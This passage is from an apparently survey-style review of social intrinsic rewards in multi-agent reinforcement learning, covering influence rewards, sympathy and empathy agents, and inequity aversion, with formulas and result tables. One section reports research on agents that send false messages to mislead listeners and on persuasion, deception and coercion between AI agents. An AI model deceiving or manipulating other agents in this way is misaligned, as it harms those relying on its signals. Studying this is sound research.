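| Move (20%) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Stand still (80%) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

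When K moves, its reward is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.74) \approx 0.92$. Standing still earns much less because K usually stands still, so J's marginal policy is already close to J's response to it. K can't earn 0.92 at every step by always moving, because J's marginal policy would then match J's response to moving and the influence reward would fall to zero.

The average reward of 0.25 is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other:

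$$I(A_k; A_j) = \sum_{a_k} p(a_k)\,D_{KL}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k)\,\|\,p(a_j)\big)$$

The influence reward is zero if J ignores K. If J's responses did not change, K would earn the highest average reward, 0.37, by moving half the time. Jaques and colleagues expected agents with high mutual information to coordinate better. They rewarded each action separately, instead of using the average, so that an agent could more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

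### Influence through visible actions

All three main experiments used five agents that learned from images of the game. The baseline agents trained on their own extrinsic reward with A3C, a standard learning algorithm. For each design, the researchers chose the best settings from a random search, trained agents with those settings on five random seeds, and reported 99.5% confidence intervals across the seeds.

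In the first experiment, some agents, called influencers, acted first at each step, and the others saw their actions before choosing their own. The influencers' reward was calculated directly from the other agents' policies, which required a central system with access to every agent's network. In a control group, agents saw one another's actions but received no reward for influence.

In Cleanup, seeing others' actions helped agents, but the influence reward eventually raised collective return significantly further. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues considered the influence reward essential for any reasonable learning.

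The result for Cleanup is harder to interpret because, in the best settings, the agents being influenced also received the influence reward. They therefore had a reason to react to the influencer even when this brought them no apples. Only one of the five agents was an influencer. In Harvest, three of the five were influencers and the other two received no extra reward. Neither game's best settings used the KL divergence itself, but the researchers found that the choice of measure made little difference to the results.

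A smaller game shows the reward's effect more directly. One agent sits in a locked box, while another can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. The free agent never opened the box when it had only its extrinsic reward, but with the influence reward it did so in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. In an episode the researchers plotted, its influence reward jumped when the box opened.

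### Movements that signalled apples

In one high-scoring Cleanup group, the single influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered around as they waited for apples to grow. The influencer's movements became a signal that apples were available.

Jaques and colleagues describe two moments of high influence. In one, the influencer headed for an apple that a nearby agent could not see, and this changed what the nearby agent was likely to do next. In the other, an agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether any apples had grown. The influencer could see the whole field but did not go there, which indicated that no apples had grown.

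The habit earned influence because it made the influencer's actions informative. If the influencer had wandered like the others, they could have learned little from its movements about where the apples were, and would have had less reason to respond. The researchers compared the signal to the waggle dance of bees and saw a similar effect in Harvest. But if this group used the best Cleanup setting, the other agents also earned influence reward for responding, so apples may not have been their only incentive.

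### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, every agent also sent one symbol per step, which the others received at the next step. The best settings used nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The symbols had no fixed meaning and sending them carried no penalty, a setup economists call cheap talk. Selfish agents usually fail to learn to use such a channel.

Each agent had one policy for acting and another for sending messages. The action policy trained only on extrinsic reward. The message policy could also earn influence reward, based on how much a message changed the others' next actions. In the control group, both policies trained only on extrinsic reward.

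The influence agents learned faster than the control group and had significantly higher collective returns for most of training in both games. In the best Cleanup setting, the message policy received no extrinsic reward, so the influence reward alone was enough to train useful communication. In Harvest, the best setting combined the influence and extrinsic rewards.

The influence agents' symbols also matched what the sender was doing more reliably. Their messages had above-average influence in fewer than 10% of steps. In those steps, a message was closely related to the listener's next action, while the control group showed almost no such relationship.

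### A learned model of the other agents

The third experiment removed the need for access to other agents' policies. Each agent had an additional network that learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. The agent used these predictions to estimate how the others would have acted if it had chosen a different action.

Predictions are less reliable for agents that are out of sight, so an agent earned influence reward only for influencing agents it could see. This may have encouraged agents to stay close together. Control agents learned to make the same predictions but earned no influence reward. They did better than the baseline, but the influence agents did better still in both games.

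The supplement to the paper compares the final collective returns with those that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity aversion:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

No single version of influence beat inequity aversion in both games. The learned model did best in Cleanup, but in Harvest it scored only about 100 points above the baseline. The inequity-aversion scores come from the earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gaps.

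The Harvest results exclude runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because collective return is misleadingly high when fewer agents compete for them. As a further check, Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by equality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

They also trained agents with a prosocial weight, which worked best at 0.85 in both games. Collective return rose, but it was divided very unequally among the agents. In Cleanup, every group with a collective return above 20 had at least one agent with a return of zero or less.

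### Later attempts to repeat the results

*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) tested the learned-model version again with groups of five. In Cleanup, it did only slightly better than independent learners and about as well as curiosity, a reward for reaching situations that an agent predicts badly. In Harvest, influence and most of the other methods had similar returns.

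However, they trained for at most one million steps. Jaques and colleagues increased the influence reward gradually and reported taking between 20 million and 350 million steps to reach full strength. The later test is therefore good evidence that the influence reward does not help quickly, but weak evidence about its effect over longer training.

The master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in either game. It combined curiosity with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its future, and used a different learning algorithm without tuning its settings. These tests therefore did not reproduce the large gains from influence, though neither closely replicated the original experiments.

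### Influence without concern

The influence reward has no term for what happens to the other agent. In the example with K and J, suppose the field is empty, so J gains nothing when K draws it away from the river. J's probabilities are the same as before, so K still earns 0.92 for moving. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) states that the agent earns the reward "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". An agent also earns nothing for feeding a partner that cannot act, because the partner has no actions to influence.

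The locked-box result is compatible with this. Opening the box helped the other agent, but the influence reward came from the change in that agent's behaviour, so trapping a free agent could also earn the reward.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may be able to influence one another uncooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the balance between extrinsic and influence reward. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) consider the KL divergence of limited use for encouraging cooperation because it measures how much another agent's behaviour changes but not in what way.

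Shah and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions can carry about its own future state. Empowerment is high if the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. In their model, an egoistic agent maximises its own empowerment, while an altruistic one maximises another agent's.

The altruistic version of empowerment differs from influence, although both depend on mutual information. An agent that blocks a doorway may strongly influence another agent's route, but it reduces the other's empowerment by leaving it fewer places to go. Moving aside increases the other's empowerment. Empowerment measures only what an agent is able to do, so it would be the same for a hungry agent and a well-fed one if both had the same options.

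### Can a listener ignore unhelpful messages?

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem of uncooperative influence. A listener can ignore a message, and its action policy trains only on extrinsic reward. It should therefore respond only to messages that help it get more of that reward, so an agent could gain influence only by sending useful information.

To support this, they compared 100 combinations of settings and random seeds and found that agents that were influenced by messages more often also tended to earn more extrinsic reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't establish it, because some settings may have produced better learners, which both collected more apples and used messages more.

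The argument also shows only that listening must help on average. Suppose a listener gets 0 points for staying where it is, loses 0.4 points' worth of time by walking to the field, and gains 1 point if it finds an apple there. If a message announcing apples is true with probability $p$, following it yields $p - 0.4$ points on average. The listener therefore benefits from following these messages whenever $p$ is above 0.4, even if more than half of them are false. A false message can give its sender as much influence as a true one.

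According to Jaques and colleagues, a sender has no reason to mislead a listener it meets repeatedly, because the sender would lose influence over time. They note that this may not be true of a single encounter. The sender in the example could also mislead its listener quite often before the listener would do better by ignoring it.

Listeners that keep learning can defend themselves against a selfish sender. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-interested agent learned to send false messages to a cooperative team. When the team could continue training alongside this agent, it learned to counteract the messages and recovered its performance, while the self-interested agent did significantly worse. The sender was pursuing its own extrinsic reward instead of influence, but any listener that stops learning before it meets a misleading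 sender is vulnerable in the same way.

A listener that no longer learns can still check messages against the sender's behaviour. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes that agents record whether others' messages match their observed actions, and disregard messages from those that prove unreliable. This works only for claims the listener can check.

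*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examines persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, likewise treats finding what a target cannot verify as a skill needed for deception. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that receives a false signal about apples outside its view can discover that it is false only by going there.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language models for games in which players hide their roles. It gives one reward for inferring hidden information and another for changing other players' beliefs or decisions, because a player can sway a vote without an accurate picture of the game.

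### Rewarding only useful influence

Several later designs still reward influence but add a measure of benefit. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, reward an agent for helping its teammates' expected returns reach their targets. In a task where two agents must open doors and meet in the same room, their method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the original influence reward. The method also rewarded agents for exploring new combinations of actions, so the improvement may not come from the new definition of influence alone.

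*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates how much an action affects teammates from whether the effect is useful. The method first predicts how the teammates' positions and other features would differ over the next three steps if the agent had acted differently. It then multiplies this effect by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which is higher when the team's prospects have improved more than expected. An agent therefore receives little reward for forcing a teammate off course, even if its influence is large.

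They compared it with the original influence reward over five random seeds. The scores are average team returns, and higher is better even when they are negative:

| Game | No influence reward | Original influence reward | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, 5 agents | 34.1 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Predator Prey, 10 agents | 15.3 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Cooperative Navigation | −24.5 | −23.9 | −18.8 |
| Cooperative Competitive | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

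The original reward clearly helped in Predator Prey, where agents chase prey together, but hardly at all in Cooperative Navigation. In five-agent Predator Prey, removing the gate that checks usefulness reduced MAGIC's score to 47.3. Considering effects only one step ahead reduced it more, to 41.8, so delayed effects mattered at least as much as the gate.

The agents in these comparisons all learned from a shared team reward, so that reward is an obvious standard of benefit for the gate to use. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, also combines an agent's influence on others' actions with the value of those actions to the team. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent has its own reward, so a designer would have to decide whose benefit counts and give the agents information about that benefit.

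Zhou and colleagues address games with separate rewards through agents that they call Reciprocators. These measure how much one agent's action changes another's expected return. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus what it has already returned. Its intrinsic reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{balance} \times \text{effect of its action on the partner's expected return}.$$

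If the balance is +2, the Reciprocator receives a reward of 3 for an action that raises its partner's expected return by 1.5, and −3 for one that lowers it by 1.5. If the balance is −2, the signs reverse and the Reciprocator is rewarded for harming its partner. The weight it gives to its partner's return therefore depends on the balance and can be negative.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners mostly defected and averaged −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner played against a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03, close to the −1 each would get by always cooperating. In the game Coins, two Reciprocators also learned to collect mostly their own coins. But the method assumes that every agent can observe the full state of the game and everyone's rewards, information that the original influence reward was designed not to require.

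## Sympathy: inferring another agent's goals and adjusting the weight

The agents in this section estimate another agent's goals from its situation or behaviour, whereas an agent with a fixed prosocial weight has to know other agents' rewards. One design also recalculates at every step how much weight to give those goals.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) introduces Empathic DQN, a method meant to stop agents from harming bystanders that their reward function leaves out, such as a cat in a room that a robot is cleaning. It extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values. The action value $Q(x,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and then acts as well as it can.

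An Empathic DQN agent has two such networks. The first learns ordinary, selfish values. After each step, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and calculates what its selfish network would expect from there. The second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict a weighted sum of the two:

$$s\left[r + \gamma \max_a Q(x', a)\right] + (1-s)\,\gamma \max_a Q(x'_{\text{swap}}, a)$$

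Here $x'$ is the next state, $x'_{\text{swap}}$ is the same state with the agents' places swapped, and $s$ is the agent's selfishness, a constant between 0 and 1. When $s = 1$, the agent is an ordinary DQN.

In the first test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed operative. When the two collided, the one that had been above or to the right of the other harmed it. The episode ended if the cat harmed the robot, and the cat left the grid if the robot harmed it. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

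In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. An agent's first battery was worth 1, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. The nine batteries would be worth 5.4 in total if the robot took them all, and 7.4 if the two split them five to four. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

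The method works only as far as the two agents want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. Fear of physical harm applies to many kinds of agents, but many other rewards are specific to one agent or task. The experiments also relied on hand-written code to construct the swapped state, even when the robot could not see the cat. Bussmann and colleagues suggest combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what the other agent values.

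### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which an agent's observed behaviour is close to optimal. Usually more than one reward function fits. An agent that walks from A to B may be trying to reach B or to get away from A. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good.

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this method to estimate another agent's goals. They assumed that both agents' rewards depend on the same events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and that the agents differ only in how much they value each event. The learner observes the other agent's states and actions but never its rewards.

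A network first learns to predict the other agent's actions by giving each one a score, with higher scores for likelier actions. The method then treats the scores as action values and works backwards. An action's value should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows, so the inferred reward is

$$\hat r = \hat Q(x,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(x',a').$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an action that scores 8 and leads to a state with a best score of 5 has an inferred reward of 3.5. The method then finds the event values that best fit these rewards.

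The scores have no natural scale. Adding 100 to every score in one state leaves the predicted actions unchanged but alters the inferred rewards for entering and leaving that state. Senadeera and colleagues therefore multiply all the inferred event values by a constant, so that their absolute values sum to the same total as the learner's own. This corrects only the overall size, so if the method wrongly gives one event an enormous value, the rescaling shrinks the values of all the other events towards zero.

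### A weight that depends on who is better off

The learner also trains a selfish value function on its own reward. It uses this function to compare how well the two agents can expect to do after an action:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{self}}}{\max |V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{self}}|}$$

$V_{\text{other}}$ and $V_{\text{self}}$ are the agents' best action values in the next state. The denominator is the largest gap, in either direction, that any of the learner's available actions could have produced. The learner finds this gap by training a model that predicts the results of its actions. If the model is accurate, the normalised gap $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the other agent is better off.

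The gap determines the learner's selfishness, which in turn determines the reward it trains on:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}, \qquad R = s\,r_{\text{self}} + (1-s)\,\hat r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{other}}$ is the rescaled inferred reward, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly selfishness responds to the gap.

Suppose the other agent is ahead by 4 after the learner's action and the largest possible gap is 10, so the normalised gap is +0.4. With $c = 5$, selfishness is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, and the learner mainly counts its own reward. If the other agent were behind by 4, the normalised gap would be −0.4 and selfishness would be about 0.12. With $c = 1$, these selfishness values are about 0.60 and 0.40. With $c = 0$, the two rewards always count equally.

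Normalising discards the absolute size of the gap. If the other agent is ahead by the same amount whatever the learner does, the normalised gap is 1, whether that amount is 0.1 or 100. The printed formula for the gap also omits the rescaling, so the comparison still depends on the arbitrary scale of the inferred values.

The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how much $c$ can matter, if its payoffs stand in for expected returns. Against a defector, cooperating gives the learner 0 and its partner 4, a normalised gap of 1. With $c = 1$, selfishness is 0.73 and the mixed reward for cooperating is $0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.08$. Defecting gives both agents 1, so its mixed reward is also 1, and the learner cooperates. With $c = 5$, selfishness rises to 0.99, the mixed reward for cooperating falls to 0.03, and the learner defects. The learner switches from cooperating to defecting at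 $c \approx 1.1$. Against a cooperator, it cooperates at both $c = 1$ and $c = 5$.

### Experiments with a ghost and a closed door

Senadeera and colleagues compared the method with fully selfish agents, fully altruistic agents and agents with a constant degree of selfishness, in an adversarial game and an assistive one. The constant weights follow *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), in which agents receive a list of other agents' possible value functions, with probabilities, and weigh them by fixed "caring coefficients". In one of its examples, an agent that ignores others leaves the fridge open in a shared kitchen and spoils the next user's ingredients.

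The adversarial game was Pacman. The learner received a reward of 10 per pellet, 100 for finishing them all and 50 for harming the ghost. It could harm the ghost only for a short time after eating a power pellet. It lost 500 if the ghost killed it and 1 for each step that brought no other reward. The ghost chased the learner with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved at random.

With $c = 1$, the sympathetic agent had high win rates on maps of three sizes. It won more often than the selfish agent and harmed the ghost less. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that it won more often because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. Some constant weights also combined many wins with little harm, but others did not, so the main practical benefit of adjusting the weight was not having to search for a good constant.

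The inferred rewards may have mattered more than the adjustments to the weight. On the smallest map, the method inferred a reward of −290 for the ghost when it was harmed, and the learner's average selfishness when it harmed the ghost was 0.27. The mixed reward was therefore about $0.27 \times 50 - 0.73 \times 290 \approx -198$, and it would have been negative at any selfishness below 0.85. The method also inferred a reward of −257 for the ghost's ordinary steps, almost as bad as being harmed, which suggests the method captured the ghost's goals only roughly.

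In the assistive game, the learner and another agent each collected pellets of their own colour. Only the learner could open a door, and it lost 1 point for doing so. In the first layout, the other agent could not reach any of its pellets until the door opened. In the second, only one of its pellets was behind the door.

The selfish agent had no reason to open the door. The sympathetic agent opened it in both layouts and still usually collected all its own pellets, but it opened the door a little less often in the second layout. In that layout, the other agent might be far away when the door opened, and the inferred reward for opening it was −2.3, compared with 10.8 in the first. The sympathetic agent still helped because it inferred a positive reward for the other agent's pellets. Agents with some constant weights opened the door more often but won less often.

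The average selfishness during key events depended on $c$:

| $c$ | Opening the door, layout 1 | Opening the door, layout 2 | Harming the ghost | Being killed by the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

In the last two columns, the agent gives most weight to the ghost when about to harm it and most weight to itself when about to die, as intended. But with $c = 1$, selfishness cannot exceed 0.73 if the normalised gap stays within its limits, so the reported 0.86 suggests that the model of possible next states was inaccurate around Pacman's deaths.

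Changing $c$ had little effect on behaviour in Pacman, except when it was set to 0. In the assistive game, higher values made the agent open the door more often but win less. In the second layout, the method inferred that the other agent disliked the learner eating its own pellets, and assigned that agent a reward of −3.3 for each one. Eating a pellet gave the learner a reward of 10, so it lowered the learner's mixed reward only when selfishness was below about 0.25. Senadeera and colleagues recommend $c = 1$ for these games.

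In all these experiments, one agent learned and the other followed a fixed policy. The ghost could not learn to exploit Pacman's restraint, and the agent behind the door could not learn to reciprocate or to wait for help instead of acting on its own. Senadeera and colleagues state that their method is not for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The results show that an agent can learn to be considerate of a bystander, but not whether sympathy would produce cooperation in a social dilemma.

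### Reading the other through one's own values

*Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022) distinguishes sympathy, which identifies another agent's goals, from empathy, which also relates those goals to one's own. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) implements empathy in this sense by using the learner's own experience to interpret another agent, as the self-decoder does in the coupling experiments.

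The 2023 version of *EMOTE* explains the method with an example in which the learner wants green pellets and another agent wants red ones. When the other agent walks left towards a red pellet, the learner's own value function does not account for this move. The Imagination Network therefore alters the scene until the learner would choose the same action, here by swapping the two colours. The learner then uses its own value for the altered scene as an estimate of the other agent's value for the real one. It works backward from these values to the other agent's rewards in the same way as before.

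The Imagination Network learns by minimising

$$(1-\delta) \times \text{error in predicting the action} + \delta \times \text{change to the scene},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term discourages unnecessary changes, so that walls and floors stay as they are. Empathic DQN exchanges only the agents' positions, while EMOTE can also change what the objects in the scene mean.

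The estimates come from the learner's own value function, so they are already on the same scale as its rewards. EMOTE also arrives at a single reward function, but only by assuming that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values about as much. If the other agent cared half as much about its pellets, EMOTE might still assign them their full value, because the agent could walk towards them in the same way.

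The researchers replaced the inference step of the 2022 sympathy agent with EMOTE and kept its moving weight. They tested two versions, one that alters the scene feature by feature and one that alters it as a whole image. The hand-written version in the last column follows fixed rules for altering the scene:

| Game and measure | Selfish | 2022 sympathy agent | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written |
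|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 1: wins | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Assistive 2: wins | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: other harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 1: wins | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial 2: other harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
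| Adversarial 2: wins | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Most of these rates have margins of 0.05 to 0.15, so small differences mean little. EMOTE's clearest improvements were in Assistive 2 and Adversarial 1. In Adversarial 1, the earlier agent harmed the other almost as often as a selfish agent did and won much less. It had not inferred that the other agent disliked being harmed, and it had given large negative values to ordinary steps and to pressing a button. The researchers attribute this to the rescaling, since these two values dominated the total.

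In Adversarial 2, every considerate agent won far less often than the selfish one. In a game with two other agents, EMOTE had only a small advantage over other kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. A selfish learner took an average of 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's, compared with 1.75 and 1.08 for the image version of EMOTE and 1.90 and 1.26 for an older method called Relative Entropy. All three won about equally often.

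A person can inspect EMOTE's altered scenes to see how the learner interprets the other agent. In the adversarial games, the button determines which agent can harm the other. The altered scenes usually reversed the button's status, so a state that endangered the other agent became one that endangered the learner.

EMOTE needs a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models, and it works poorly if the agents' goals have little in common. The self-referenced estimates of Mohamed and colleagues also rely on the learner's own reward, but they don't involve altering the scene.

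### When the other agent also has social motives

Inverse reinforcement learning becomes harder if the observed agent cares about others too. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have a prosocial weight above 1/3, or it may get a reward of its own for cooperating. A learner that confuses these explanations could misjudge what the agent would want in another situation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate an agent's altruism from its own rewards by observing the same agents in different groups. If an agent is altruistic, its behaviour depends on what its current partners want. They prove that observing each agent in two groups can be enough to recover its prosocial weight exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant. The groups must affect the game in sufficiently different ways, and the proof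 assumes that the agents respond almost optimally to one another.

They then tested the method in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The method inferred each chef's rewards from 1,000 recorded episodes. An AI partner then used these inferred rewards to help a chef, with whatever prosocial weight the researchers chose. They measured the error by comparing the chef's results with those under a partner that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairs of chefs and 0.330 when they covered only one pair, on a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

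An older method that observed a single pair had an error of 0.450. With this method, raising the chef's prosocial weight did not improve its performance and sometimes made it worse. A high weight on another agent's reward can therefore be harmful if the estimate of that reward is wrong.

### Expected returns and bodily needs

The sympathy function and homeostatic coupling both favour the agent that is worse off. The sympathy function does this by changing the weight, whereas homeostatic coupling keeps the weight fixed and relies on the shape of the drive.

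The two also define "worse off" differently. Drive depends on an agent's current bodily state, while the sympathy function compares expected returns. Suppose a well-fed agent has one pellet left to collect, and a hungry agent has twenty within reach. If each pellet is worth the same, the well-fed agent has the lower expected return, so it is worse off under the sympathy function even though it isn't hungry.

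The sympathy function also doesn't account for needs that both agents share. If their prospects are equally poor or equally good, the gap is zero and selfishness is 0.5. With coupling, a starving partner would still affect the agent differently from a full one.

The sympathy function also doesn't depend on how the other agent behaves. The ghost chases Pacman on most of its moves, but the ghost's reward still counts for more than Pacman's whenever the ghost's prospects are worse. By contrast, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), every agent learns, and how much an agent shares with a partner depends on how the partner's actions affect it.

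## Results when several motives face the same games

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one or two motives. Mohamed and colleagues compared three. They trained agents in Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest, and varied whether the agents could see one another's rewards or had to estimate them. The comparison did not include influence rewards, sympathy or homeostatic coupling.

All three motives use the running sums from the work on inequity aversion, in which past rewards fade over time. Benevolence, the simplest, multiplies the others' average running sum by a weight and adds the result to an agent's reward. Social value orientation adds a mixture of the agent's own sum and the others' average, in proportions set by an angle. Inequity aversion uses the same envy and guilt penalties as before.

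### Escape Room

In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step whether to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. If at least half of the agents (rounded up) pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there earns 10. With five agents, three have to pull, so the highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17. An episode lasts at most five steps.

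A selfish agent never has a reason to pull, since only the agents at the door benefit. Suppose two of the five agents are pulling and two are at the door. If the fifth also pulls, it loses 1 point and the two at the door gain 10 each, which raises the average reward of the other four by 5. Pulling is therefore worthwhile for an agent with a benevolence weight above 0.2. If fewer than two others are pulling, the agent loses 1 point and nobody benefits.

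### Estimating rewards from one's own experience

Agents that cannot see the others' rewards start by learning a model of their own. The model $f_i$ predicts agent $i$'s reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The agent then applies this model to the experience of another agent $j$:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

The result is a self-referenced estimate, the reward that agent $i$ would expect in $j$'s place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples assigns a reward of about 1 to another agent that eats an apple. The self-decoder in the coupling experiments also relies on the agent's own experience, but it estimates the partner's bodily state instead of a reward.

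Agents cannot see each other's rewards, but during training each agent receives the others' observations and actions and uses them to estimate those rewards. The estimates match the true rewards only if all agents get the same reward for the same event. An agent that always cleans could lose the ability to predict the reward for eating an apple, so each agent stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training its reward model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while this model learns.

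A running sum counts only past rewards, so a cleaner has a low sum even when apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an optional look-ahead. The agent applies its critic, a network that predicts future returns, to the other agent's position and adds a share of the prediction to the other agent's running sum.

Suppose an eater has a running sum of 5, a cleaner has 0, and one third of the critic's prediction is added to each sum. If the critic predicts 9 more points from the eater's position and 18 more from the cleaner's, the totals become 8 and 6, and the gap shrinks from 5 to 2. If it predicted the same for both positions, the gap would stay at 5. The look-ahead therefore helps inequity aversion only if the critic predicts more points from the cleaner's position than from the eater's.

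### Changing the reward or the policy update

The social term can enter an agent's learning in two places. The first is the reward, as in most of the designs described so far. The critic then learns to predict the combined reward, and the agent tries to maximise it.

The second is the policy update, the step that makes an action more or less likely. An ordinary agent strengthens an action if things went better afterward than its critic predicted. In the second design, the agent also scores how things went for each of the others:

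$$\text{score}_j = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j)$$

Here $V_i$ is the critic's prediction. If another agent eats an apple and moves from a position worth 6 to one worth 5.5, its score is 1 + 0.99 × 5.5 − 6, or about 0.4. If someone instead strips the patch beside it and the value of its position falls from 6 to 4, its score is about −2. The learning agent adds up these scores over the following steps and combines them with its own, so it becomes less likely to repeat an action that left others worse off than expected.

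One design puts inequity aversion in the reward, so an agent loses points when it is ahead and can learn to avoid being ahead. The other applies it in the policy update, where being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, so nothing directly discourages the agent from staying ahead.

### Choosing the settings

Each agent learned independently with PPO. To choose settings for each design, Mohamed and colleagues trained each candidate setting with three random seeds and scored it by its mean return minus the standard deviation. For example, returns of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 would score 900, while returns of 500, 1,100 and 1,700 would score only 500 despite their higher mean.

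They chose settings twice, once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. They then trained agents from scratch with the chosen settings on eight new seeds, and did not change the settings after seeing the results. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use the settings chosen by collective return, with 95% intervals across the eight seeds.

The rule protects against reporting a lucky run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single design choice, because the designs also differ in their tuned weights. The search covered only 40 candidates in Harvest, compared with 108 in Cleanup with five agents.

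### Opening the door and sharing the cost

Independent learners in Escape Room ended with about 0 points. Benevolent agents given the true rewards reached the maximum of 17. Inequity-averse agents also reached 17, whether their reward used true rewards or estimates.

The successful inequity-averse agents had a guilt weight of 1 and no envy. If two such agents keep pulling while a third stays out, the third gets further ahead at every step, so its guilt penalty is about 0.5 at the first step, 1 at the second and 1.5 at the third. If it joins them, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. Guilt can therefore make an agent join two others who are already pulling, but it gives no agent a reason to pull first.

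When the policy update used estimates, benevolent agents averaged 15.7 points and agents with a social value orientation averaged only 4.7 ± 8.2. At the chosen angle of 60°, social value orientation lets the other agents' average score count at most 1.73 times as much as the agent's own. At the chosen weight, it counted 1.24 times as much, compared with three times under benevolence. Agents with inequity aversion in the policy update earned no points.

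In the groups that reached 17 points, the same two agents earned 10 in every episode and the same three lost 1. To spread the losses more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's average returns over past episodes. An agent that has been ahead discounts its own gains, so it might count a 10-point exit as only 5. With this record, inequity-averse agents using estimates averaged 13.1 points, and the poorest gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1.

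Most of the lost points came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three pull 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Giving agents a shared, accurate ledger changed little because they still could not tell from it who should pull this time.

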